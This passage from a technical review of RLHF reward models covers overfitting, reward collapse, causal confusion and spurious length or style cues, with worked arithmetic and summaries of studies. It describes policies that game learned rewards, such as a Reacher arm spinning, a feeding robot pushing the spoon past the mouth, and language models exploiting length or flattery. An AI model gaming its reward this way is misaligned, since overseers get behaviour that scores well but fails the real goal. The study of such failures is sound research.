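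The advantage for reward models is much less secure. When the experimenters repeated the two gap-seeking rules with five seeds, the benchmark score improved by an average of 0.277 with double reversed Thompson sampling (standard deviation 0.025) and 0.282 with DeltaUCB (standard deviation 0.011). Random choice achieved almost exactly the same improvement in the main comparison. DeltaUCB's original improvement of 0.339 is about five standard deviations above its average in the repeated runs, so something other than the seed probably differed between the two sets of runs. The fine-tuning gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101 (standard deviation 0.006 for each).

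DeltaQwen is an extreme case of the same split. It needs no judge because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best fine-tuned language model in the table and by far the worst reward model, which the experimenters attribute to a lack of variety in the pairs. DPO doesn't train a policy on a separate reward model, so a good result from DPO is no evidence that a reward model trained on the same comparisons would be safe to optimise.

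### Saving labels and preventing degeneracy

A selection rule saves labels if the policy reaches a given level of performance after fewer comparisons. To prevent degeneracy, the rule must choose comparisons that lead to similar, good policies even when reward models are trained from different starting weights. Most of these experiments measure only the label savings. Those savings are valuable when people's time is expensive, but the reward may still be arbitrary in situations the policy doesn't reach.

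Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, come closer to testing the reward itself, because their policies train from scratch on a finished reward function. They begin with a fixed dataset of unlabelled trajectories and ask for just ten comparisons. Their rule trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function V, which estimates the return that follows from a state. It then looks for two trajectories that maximise

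|[Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)] − [Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂)]|,

where i and j are two of the models. Suppose model i values the trajectories at 10 and 6. If model j values them at 7 and 3, the score is 0, because the models differ only by a constant and agree that the first trajectory is better by 4. If model j values them at 3 and 7, the score is 8, and a label would show which model has the order right. Using values instead of rewards directs the questions to disagreements that could change the policy.

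On seven robot-arm tasks, with policies trained the same way, the average normalised score was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries chosen by disagreement and 83 with the new rule. Much of the improvement over random queries came from peg insertion, where the score rose from 14 to 79, and sweeping, where it rose from 29 to 79.

These scores are still an imperfect test of the reward. Training on a fixed dataset tends to keep the policy close to behaviour in the data, so the policy has little opportunity to find false peaks elsewhere and can do fairly well even when the reward is meaningless. Yang and colleagues checked this by running the same training algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere. On a pushing task, the zero reward scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for their method, so their method's high score there is hardly evidence of a good reward. On the sweeping task, the zero reward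 scored 29.0, slightly more than the 28.7 achieved with random queries. The reward model apparently learned nothing useful about sweeping from ten random comparisons, though it did from ten well-chosen ones.

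## When does a reward model overfit, and what does that do to its rewards?

A flexible network can fit almost any set of comparisons perfectly, even a poorly chosen one. Researchers blame overfitting for much of what goes wrong in RLHF, but they use the word for three different things. One is that, as training continues, a reward model gets worse at predicting new comparisons from the same source. Another is that the gaps between its rewards grow without limit. The third is that it fits the labels so completely that the loss function, rather than the data, determines the rewards.

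### A worse loss with the same rankings

Ouyang and colleagues found that a language reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after one pass through the training data (an epoch). The model may have learned a worse reward or just become overconfident.

Suppose a reward model orders 70% of new pairs correctly and puts a gap of 1 between the two rewards in every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training multiplies all the rewards by 5, the loss rises to 1.51, because each wrong prediction now has a loss of about 5. The accuracy is still 70%, the highest-reward response to every prompt is the same as before, and dividing the rewards by 5 would undo the change.

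Multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect on the policy as cutting the KL penalty to a fifth of its strength. If two responses start out equally likely and the penalty has strength 1, the best policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 1, and 99.3% of the time when they differ by 5. The larger rewards move the policy further from the starting model, but making the penalty five times stronger exactly cancels this effect. Growth in the gaps between rewards does more harm when some gaps grow much faster than others.

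### Why the gaps keep growing

For a single comparison, let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the other. The loss is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

which is 0.127 at d = 2 and 0.0067 at d = 5. Its slope is −1/(1 + eᵈ), which is never zero, so the loss has no minimum and a wider gap always improves the fit. If people judge the same pair repeatedly and disagree, the best gap is finite. But a single label is always unanimous, and preference datasets usually have only one label per pair. A network that can order every training pair correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards.

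But the growth slows quickly. With very small training steps, the time to reach a gap of d is proportional to d + eᵈ − 1. A gap of 2 takes about 8 units of time, a gap of 5 takes 152, and a gap of 10 takes about 22,000. In practice, the gap depends on when training stops.

A penalty on large gaps gives a finite answer. If the total to be minimised is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + (λ/2)d²,

the minimum is where λd = 1/(1 + eᵈ). This gives a gap of 3.36 if λ = 0.01, 1.63 if λ = 0.1 and 0.40 if λ = 1. The label determines only the direction of the gap, and whoever chose λ determined its size. With 1,000 labels on the same pair, 731 of them for one response, the best gap without a penalty is 1. Adding the penalty with λ = 0.1 to the summed loss changes it by only about 0.0005, so the penalty matters mainly where labels are scarce.

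### One label against a thousand

When some options are compared much less often than others, overfitting can make a reward model rank them wrongly as well as exaggerate the gaps between them. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, a fully trained reward model puts it infinitely far above the first, and the policy chooses it. If it loses, the policy chooses correctly, but the gap between the first and third options is infinite when it should be 1.

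Zhu and colleagues say the root cause of overfitting and overoptimisation is that the loss function handles such uneven data poorly. But poor coverage is at least as important a cause, since the same loss would work well if people had compared both pairs 1,000 times. Overfitting worsens the problem by letting one label produce a larger reward gap than a thousand others.

The example also helps explain why developers often stop after one epoch. If all rewards start equal, a single training step on the whole dataset gives each option a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the first option beats the second in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with the third. The three scores are +461, −462 and +1, so the policy correctly chooses the first option. However, a single step also favours options that appear often. An option that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons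 scores +200, while one that wins 9 of 10 scores only +8.

Iterative data smoothing, the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels during training. Each label y starts at 1 or 0. After each epoch, the reward model predicts the probability P of that choice, and the algorithm moves the label towards the prediction:

y_new = (1 − β)y + βP.

The model trains on the new labels in the next epoch. In the language-model experiments, β was 0.7, so a label of 1 becomes 0.72 if the model predicts 60%.

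The method relies on rewards changing faster for pairs that people have compared many times. For these pairs, the gap between the two rewards becomes roughly right before the labels have moved much. If people have compared a pair only once, its label moves to match the model's prediction before the rewards have changed much.

The result for a single label turns out to be familiar. Write α for the reward model's step size, n for the number of times people compared the pair, and λ for β/(αn). In Zhu and colleagues' equations, the label falls by λ for each unit that the gap grows. Both stop changing when the label equals the predicted probability, which happens when

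λd = 1/(1 + eᵈ).

This equation is the same as the one for the penalty on large gaps, so for unanimous labels, smoothing acts like a penalty that weakens as a pair gets more labels.

The algorithm also has to stop in time. Where people disagree about a pair, its labels keep drifting and can settle only when both options have the same reward. If the algorithm ran forever on a large dataset with every pair compared, it would give every option the same reward, the trivial reward function that ordinary training avoids. Zhu and colleagues also designed a version that could settle at the ground truth, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary experiments.

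They first tested smoothing in simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. Ordinary training overfitted and produced policies that overoptimised. So did a pessimistic method that subtracts a margin for uncertainty, because a finite margin can't offset a reward that grows without limit. Smoothing avoided both problems, but they ran only one random seed per setting. They explain that the results depend heavily on which comparisons the simulation draws, but that is a reason to run more seeds.

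Their language-model experiments used a public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth and relabelled the comparisons, and smaller models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the new labels. With ordinary training, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing kept falling. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model overoptimised within a few thousand steps, while the ground-truth reward kept rising with smoothing.

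Each policy was trained on the version of its reward model with the lowest validation loss. Training of the ordinary reward model had therefore stopped before its loss rose, but its policy still overoptimised. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training hardly reduced held-out accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed substantially in ground-truth reward. A rising held-out loss therefore can't fully explain the bad policies.

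### When the loss determines the rewards

In reward collapse, every prompt ends up with the same pattern of rewards. Three ranked answers are enough to derive it. Suppose the rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards of the best, middle and worst answers. The loss adds ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) for each of the three gaps. Raising r₁ or lowering r₃ always reduces it, so r₁ = 1 and r₃ = 0. Only the middle reward, x, is left to choose, by minimising

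ln(1 + e^(−(1 − x))) + ln(1 + e^(−x)).

Swapping x and 1 − x leaves this expression unchanged, and it is strictly convex, so its minimum is at x = ½. The rewards are therefore 1, ½ and 0 for every prompt.

With four answers and rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the ordinary loss gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the second-best answer ties with the best. Raising the second-best answer's reward to 1 increases the loss on its pair with the best answer, but reduces the loss by slightly more across its two pairs with worse answers. If the allowed range is 0 to 5 instead, the rewards are about 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0, and the tie disappears without any new information about the answers.

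The researchers who described reward collapse in 2023 proposed using different functions of the gap for different prompts. The effect is easy to calculate for four answers with rewards between 0 and 1, where training maximises the sum of some function over all six gaps:

| Function of the gap d | Rewards, best to worst |
|---|---|
| d | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| ln d | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| −1/d | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |

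The first function suits questions with right or wrong answers, and the last suits open-ended requests, where quality varies gradually. In experiments, choosing the function by prompt significantly reduced the collapse. But the ranking doesn't indicate which function each prompt needs, so a person or another model has to supply that information. Having several people compare the same answers would also provide it, since they would disagree more often about answers of similar quality.

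It is less clear how much collapse affects ordinary RLHF, because the derivation describes the end of training, and a reward model trained for one epoch may never get close to that point.

### The spread of hidden states

A language reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. A final layer then multiplies these by its weights w and adds up the results, so the reward is w · h. The reward gap between two responses to the same prompt can grow because w grows in magnitude, the hidden states move further apart, or their difference lines up better with w.

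Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the length of w stayed near its starting value of 1, while the distance between hidden states grew and became more variable. They argue that an excessive spread in the hidden states' lengths is the main reason why reward models generalise poorly. (They call the problem over-optimisation, but they define it by the reward model's own accuracy.)

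To test this, they trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of responses from 17 language models, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. They tested these reward models on new responses to the same prompts, new prompts, responses from four unseen language models, and responses from those unseen models to new prompts. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, first with ordinary training and then with the penalty they propose. The last three columns are converted from rank correlations.

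| Reward model built on | Same prompts and models | New prompts | Unseen models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

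Accuracy barely changed on new prompts but fell by about four to six points on responses from unseen models. This looks more like a coverage problem than a failure to generalise within the training distribution, although the four unseen models' responses may also have been closer in quality and so harder to rank. The penalty recovered at most 1.2 points.

The penalty also probably doesn't work the way Hong and colleagues describe. They define it as a small number λ times the square of the average reward in a batch of comparisons. They argue that this discourages extreme rewards, but they calculate the gradient as if each reward were squared separately. When only the average is squared, rewards of +100 and −100 cancel out, so a pair can have an enormous gap and incur no penalty. The penalty does restrain the constant added to all rewards for a prompt, which comparisons don't determine. That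 constant can't change the ranking of responses to a prompt, so any benefit would have to come indirectly, through the model weights that prompts share.

More direct limits on the gap had mixed results. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set size, did slightly better than ordinary training on the two Llama models and slightly worse on the two Qwen models when both prompts and response models were new. Dividing each gap by the size of the two rewards did worst in every test. These results are hard to explain if runaway gaps are the main cause of the lost accuracy.

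The penalty made more difference to policies. When Hong and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, the ground-truth reward levelled off halfway through with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. They then compared an 8-billion-parameter penalised reward model with a public one trained on the same comparisons without the penalty. Overall accuracy on a benchmark was almost the same, at 70.2% against 70.1%, but the penalised model was more accurate on pairs with subtle differences (52.1% against 47.8%) and less accurate on easy pairs (85.0% against 88.4%). The policy trained on the penalised model gave answers 39% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model was slightly higher, at 9.0% against 8.4%.

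### Keeping what the language model knew

An earlier method regularises the hidden states more directly. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the concern that a new, randomly initialized scoring layer distorts the features learned in pretraining. They keep the layer that predicts text as well as adding the one that scores it, and train both on the same hidden states. The combined loss is

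(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

where α here sets the balance between the two. In the simplest version, the second term trains the model to produce the preferred responses. The table compares this version with ordinary training and with label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfidence, on a reward model of 2 billion parameters. The last two columns are accuracies on datasets unlike the training data.

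| Training comparisons | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Label smoothing | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | Text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

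Label smoothing helped in only one of the six comparisons with ordinary training, so overconfidence alone probably doesn't explain the lost accuracy. Preserving the language model's features helped in all six, by up to 8.4 points. But freezing the features and training only a new scoring network reduced accuracy on the original source to about 64%. The reward model needs to change its features, but not so much that it loses what it learned in pretraining.

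Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy optimises these rewards. They used a reward model trained on the entire dataset as the ground truth, and trained the reward models under test on 20,000 comparisons that it had labelled. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of up to 405 responses, the average ground-truth score reached 1.5 with the text-generation loss and 0.5 without it. In policy training, the ground-truth score soon began to fall with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. Flipping a random 25% of the labels made overoptimisation more severe for most of the other methods, but the regularised model still performed well.

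The flipped labels suggest that overfitting is harmful, because a model that memorises them learns false preferences. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because flipping labels also removes information from the data, so even a perfectly regularised model would have less to learn from.

Regularisation also adds assumptions that didn't come from the comparisons, possibly including the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining. *reWordBench* (2025) examines a different assumption, that a reward should change little when someone rewords the input. Reward models regularised this way lost less accuracy when the experimenters altered the inputs, even in ways quite unlike paraphrasing. They also selected better outputs, according to a language model acting as judge. The benefit didn't extend to safety questions, presumably because the training data had no examples written for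 safety.

### Is overfitting a cause of degeneracy?

A reward model can be degenerate without overfitting. It can predict new comparisons of A with B well and still give C an arbitrary reward. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had almost identical held-out accuracy but assigned different rewards. Overfitting also doesn't always make rewards degenerate. If it multiplies all of a model's rewards by 5, the held-out loss gets worse, but the model ranks every response exactly as before.

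A reward model can also fail because it is too simple. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) simulates responses as lists of numbers. Only the first three numbers affect the ground-truth reward, which peaks sharply where all three equal 2. The reward model is linear, so it can represent a direction of improvement but not a peak. Policies trained on it increasingly exploited the irrelevant numbers, earning a high learned reward while the ground-truth reward fell. A more flexible reward model would have been able to represent the peak better, but it would also have been easier to overfit.

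The case that overfitting contributes to degenerate rewards is strongest when labels are scarce or wrong, because long training then turns weak evidence into large rewards, which the policy is trained to maximize. The remedies that worked best in these experiments also changed other things, such as the labels or the features the network retained, so their success doesn't show how much of the harm came from overfitting. Researchers could test this more cleanly by saving the same reward model after each epoch, rescaling every version's rewards to the same spread, and training a new policy on each. Any remaining decline in policy quality would come from changes in the relative rewards, since rescaling removes the effect of overall growth.

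## How can a reward model predict preferences well and still reward the wrong behaviour?

A reward model can avoid overfitting and predict nearly every new comparison correctly, yet still train a policy that fails. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. It can happen when a feature of the behaviour occurs alongside success in the training data but doesn't cause it. The reward model can use that feature to predict the labels, and held-out comparisons from the same source don't expose the mistake because they contain the same correlation. Policy training then produces the feature without the success, because that is often the easiest way to raise the learned reward.

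In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and part of the ground-truth reward is the negative of the distance between spoon and mouth. In one dimension, let y be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The correct reward is −|y|. But most recorded runs approach the mouth from the front, where −|y| and y are equal. If the spoon goes ten centimetres past the mouth, the correct reward is −10, while a reward of y gives +10.

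The learned reward behaved roughly as if it used the signed distance instead of the absolute distance, so it encouraged the robot to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Held-out accuracy can't reveal much of this error. If only 2% of held-out pairs depend on a position behind the mouth, a reward model that gets all of them wrong can still score 98%.

### Three tasks with 52,326 comparisons

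Besides the feeding task, Tien and colleagues used Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and a task in which a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. They took a policy trained on the ground-truth reward and mixed in random actions at six rates, from 0% to 100%, to produce 324 runs ranging from expert to aimless. They paired every run with every other, and a program labelled the resulting 52,326 comparisons without error. They tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate runs, then trained new policies on the frozen rewards, with three seeds per task.

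| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on ground truth | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out poor policy training as the explanation. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so training had successfully optimised the wrong target. The relearning experiment on HalfCheetah did not include this check.

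The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joints were correlated with slightly higher rewards, and the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. A small weight rarely changes the outcome of a comparison while speeds stay within a narrow range. With a weight of 0.01, for example, a difference of 5 in speed adds only 0.05 to the reward, but a policy that reaches a speed of 1,000 gains 10. The scratching robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch because the reward model had put too much weight on the commands to two of its joints.

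More comparisons of the same kind helped some tasks more than others. As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, while success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. Reacher's success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but its average ground-truth return was far worse with the largest dataset (−42.7) than with the smallest (−13.3). HalfCheetah was an exception because its learned reward correctly favoured the better policy with the largest dataset, so Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining poor performance to policy training. HalfCheetah's ground-truth reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

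### Changing one factor at a time

The inputs to the Reacher reward model included joint angles and speeds, which the ground-truth reward doesn't depend on. Removing these distractor features raised held-out accuracy slightly and improved the policy drastically, almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, is also one that the correct reward needs.

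Enlarging the reward network steadily improved the policy only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. On Reacher with the largest dataset, the policy first improved as the network grew, then became worse than with the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies, and validation accuracy tended to fall too.

That improvement may have been large. In a later comparison, a feeding reward model with access to all the relevant features led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the main experiment. The main experiment used a network with layers of 128 and 64 units. The later model's reported distance from the training data matches the figure for a network with three layers of 256 units, which suggests that it used this larger network. If network size explains the difference in success, the original network was too small for the task, even though Tien and colleagues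 took its high accuracy as a sign of sufficient capacity. A larger network may more easily represent a reward that rises up to the mouth and falls beyond it.

They also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- One followed the Bradley–Terry model and so sometimes preferred the worse run.
- One gave less weight to earlier steps, by 1% for each step that followed.
- One skipped pairs in which both runs were poor.
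- One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Reward models trained on labels from the Bradley–Terry judge or the judge who skipped pairs had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on perfect labels, but they produced far worse policies. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

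The Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. Such mistakes can be informative when comparisons are unlimited. Here, however, more data from the same judge seemed to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Noise and distractor features were especially harmful together, perhaps because the network can use irrelevant inputs to fit wrong labels.

Skipping pairs reduces the data's coverage by removing comparisons between bad runs, so the reward model has less evidence about which bad behaviour is worse. Calling this label noise is misleading, because the judge who skipped pairs made no mistakes.

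Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model reduced performance most on the feeding task. Without information about where the food was, the reward model produced a policy that succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when it had that information. The robot itself didn't need the information to feed someone, since a policy trained on the ground-truth reward succeeded 99% of the time without it, but the reward model needed it to evaluate the result. The robot trained with the faulty reward learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. This reward was already far from the ground truth on the training data, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, so the failure was easier to detect than the others.

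The scratching task posed a different problem. A scratch counts only if the tool touches near the itch, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the quantities needed to check these conditions, but it still failed with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network had learned simple cues that held throughout a run instead of a rule whose conditions matter only in combination.

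### How far the policies moved

Tien and colleagues measured how far optimisation had taken each policy from the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the compared runs from those in the policy's own runs, then used its output to estimate the KL divergence in both directions and added the two estimates.

| Task and change | Divergence before | Divergence after |
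|---|---|---|
| Feeding: hide the food | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding: replace perfect labels with Bradley–Terry labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Scratching: remove the "scratched" input | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Feeding: remove distractors | 4.7 | 7.0 |

Bad policies usually moved further from the training data, but on Reacher with the largest dataset, the divergence was slightly lower with noisy labels than with perfect ones. Comparing the same rewards on two sets of states gives stronger evidence. The feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the ground truth than the one learned from perfect labels on the training data, but further from it on the states reached during policy training.

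Tien and colleagues subtracted the classifier's divergence estimate from the reward, at four strengths, to penalise the policy for leaving the training data. This should help if leaving the data causes the failure, but performance got worse. The classifier was fixed before policy training began, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward model's. The usual KL penalty for language models is harder to exploit in this way because it uses the starting model's actual probabilities instead of a classifier's estimate.

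### Does the reward depend on the question?

The quality of a language model's response depends on the prompt, but a reward model can reduce its loss without learning much about that dependence. Preference datasets rarely contain the same two responses under different prompts, so a model that learns which responses look good in general can fit most of the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a public reward model, replaced the prompts in its training data with others from the same dataset, and found that the reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

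They divide each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. Write Δ(x) for the gap between two responses under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number g for which

average over x of 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δ(x) − g])) = ½,

with more weight on prompts that were likelier to produce those responses. If the gap is 3 under the right prompt and 1 under another, equally likely one, then g is 2. Only 1 of the original 3 points comes from the prompt.

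A large prompt-free part of the reward can be correct, because a garbled answer is worse than a fluent one whatever the question. The gap between two responses' scores can also stay the same under a wrong prompt even when the model uses the prompt, since the wrong prompt could lower both scores equally. Such shared shifts can carry information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six public reward models to select responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score, computed on separate responses, lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

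In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question altogether. They studied mathematical reward models trained on whether solutions were correct, so their results apply only indirectly to models trained on preferences. Each model chose the best of several solutions, and the table gives the average score on four sets of mathematics problems.

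| What the reward model saw | Qwen solver, best of 16 | Llama solver, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Deleting the question preserved most of the benefit of selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent instead of understanding the problem. But supplying the wrong question erased the benefit for Llama, and changing the numbers in a question altered the scores even more than swapping questions did, so these reward models evidently use the question when they have it. Deleting the question may remove little information because a worked solution often repeats its numbers.

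### Length, style and attempts to remove them

A reward model can also predict labels from superficial features, such as length and style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that these features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. They were also unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected responses in the training data. Fine-tuning on pairs constructed to isolate these features reduced the average disagreement with people by only 6.9%.

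Mao and colleagues deliberately produced the problem with a dataset in which people preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. A reward model that uses only relative length can reach a loss of 0.50 on this data, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Under ordinary training, the model quickly learned to favour longer responses. Their remedy postpones pairs whose prompt-free gap is already large and trains on the rest, which in this dataset include more pairs with a shorter chosen response. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

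On ordinary preference data, the same remedy raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 82%. When reward models trained on another dataset chose the best of 32 responses, it raised the chosen responses' length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 35.8% to 44.7%.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone, and use the decoder's error to adjust the reward model's training. Padding and flattery shouldn't make the prompt easier to reconstruct. For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In a test with longer and shorter versions of the same answer, where a model indifferent to length would score 50%, the score rose from 24.6% to 48.0%.

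The gain was much smaller when picking the best of eight responses, with a length-adjusted win rate of 49.9% instead of 48.3%. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a good response to a harmful request often departs from what the prompt asks for. The decoder also did no better than chance at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses. It therefore adds an assumption about what should matter, and that assumption is wrong for some prompts.

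Making a reward insensitive to one feature is easier than making it correct. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's representation into parts meant to be causal and non-causal, and the model's average reward for mathematical answers hardly varied with length (a standard deviation of 0.03). But when longer answers no longer get a higher reward, a policy can exploit another feature instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty.

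Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. They prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show which happened, even if the ground-truth reward is known, because the difference may appear only in the responses of a policy trained on the corrected reward.

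### Is it a form of poor coverage?

Reward models learn many spurious features only because the comparisons lack the right counterexamples. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) designed four tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task the larger cube always had the same colour. With camera images as input, reward models trained on the picking task predicted 83% of held-out comparisons correctly, but only 17% once the colours were swapped. For the pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%.

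An average far below 50% means that the reward models consistently relied on colour. Averaging several networks prevented the failures in the two-room grid, but it would preserve this mistake because the networks share it. The labels couldn't correct the reward because coverage was poor, and the network learned this particular wrong reward because it tended to learn an easy cue.

In a version with numerical inputs instead of images, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved the ordinary reward models only marginally. More varied data helped more. When a single image-based reward model learned all four tasks, two with large red cubes and two with large blue ones, accuracy after the swap rose to 53% for picking and 59% for pulling.

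Hwang and colleagues got a larger gain by attaching a reason, "the cube is larger", to each label and training the reward difference to depend on the part of the representation aligned with that reason. Accuracy after the swap was then at least 96% on all four tasks. Policies trained on the numerical version of these rewards also did better when the colours were swapped. A program supplied the reasons, which were always right, but people's explanations may not be.

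When a misleading cue usually but not always coincides with success, a larger dataset can be enough to stop a reward model from confusing the two. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built gridworlds in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Good episodes end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a model that learns this cue rewards the agent for standing still anywhere. Whether the model learned cues like this varied with the random seed. In one test, 6 of 25 ordinary training runs failed, compared with 2 of 25 when the algorithm chose informative episodes and ranked them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary training still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons, and it became about as consistent as the ranking method only with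 1,500.

People sometimes prefer the shorter response. *BiasReducer* (2026) used a public collection to assemble 1,000 pairs in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Enough such pairs in a reward model's training data provide evidence against simply rewarding length.

Tien and colleagues' last experiment is harder to explain by coverage alone. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. This added 500 runs, more than their largest original dataset, and the new comparisons included the behaviour the reward model overrated. Test error stayed very low, but performance stayed poor. The reward model may have needed more training on the new comparisons, or each correction may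 have led the policy to another error.

If a reward model lacks an input it needs, the remedy is to add that input, because more varied data can't replace it. When a full spoon and an empty one produce identical inputs, the model must give both the same reward. Adding runs with spilled food would lower that reward for successful feeding too, unless some visible feature happened to reveal the spill. Even then, the model would depend on another coincidence. The "scratched" feature is a less clear case, because the information was already in the inputs, and a better network or better-chosen comparisons might have been enough to learn it.

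Systematic bias in the labels would also remain. Random mistakes mostly weaken a preference. If a reward gap of 1 would normally make people choose the better response 73% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels lowers this to 68% and the estimated gap to 0.78, but the same response still scores higher. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, however, the best-fitting reward favours the longer one by 0.41, and more labels would only make that estimate more precise. We can't tell from the same people's comparisons whether they value length itself or mistake it for quality.

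## Does training the reward and the policy together help or harm?

In Tien and colleagues' last experiment, training on 500 extra runs did not correct the learned reward, even though those runs included the behaviour it overrated. RLHF usually relies on such runs to correct the reward model. Because the policy and the reward model shape each other's training, an early error can lead to its own correction or perpetuate itself.

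### Overrated and underrated behaviour

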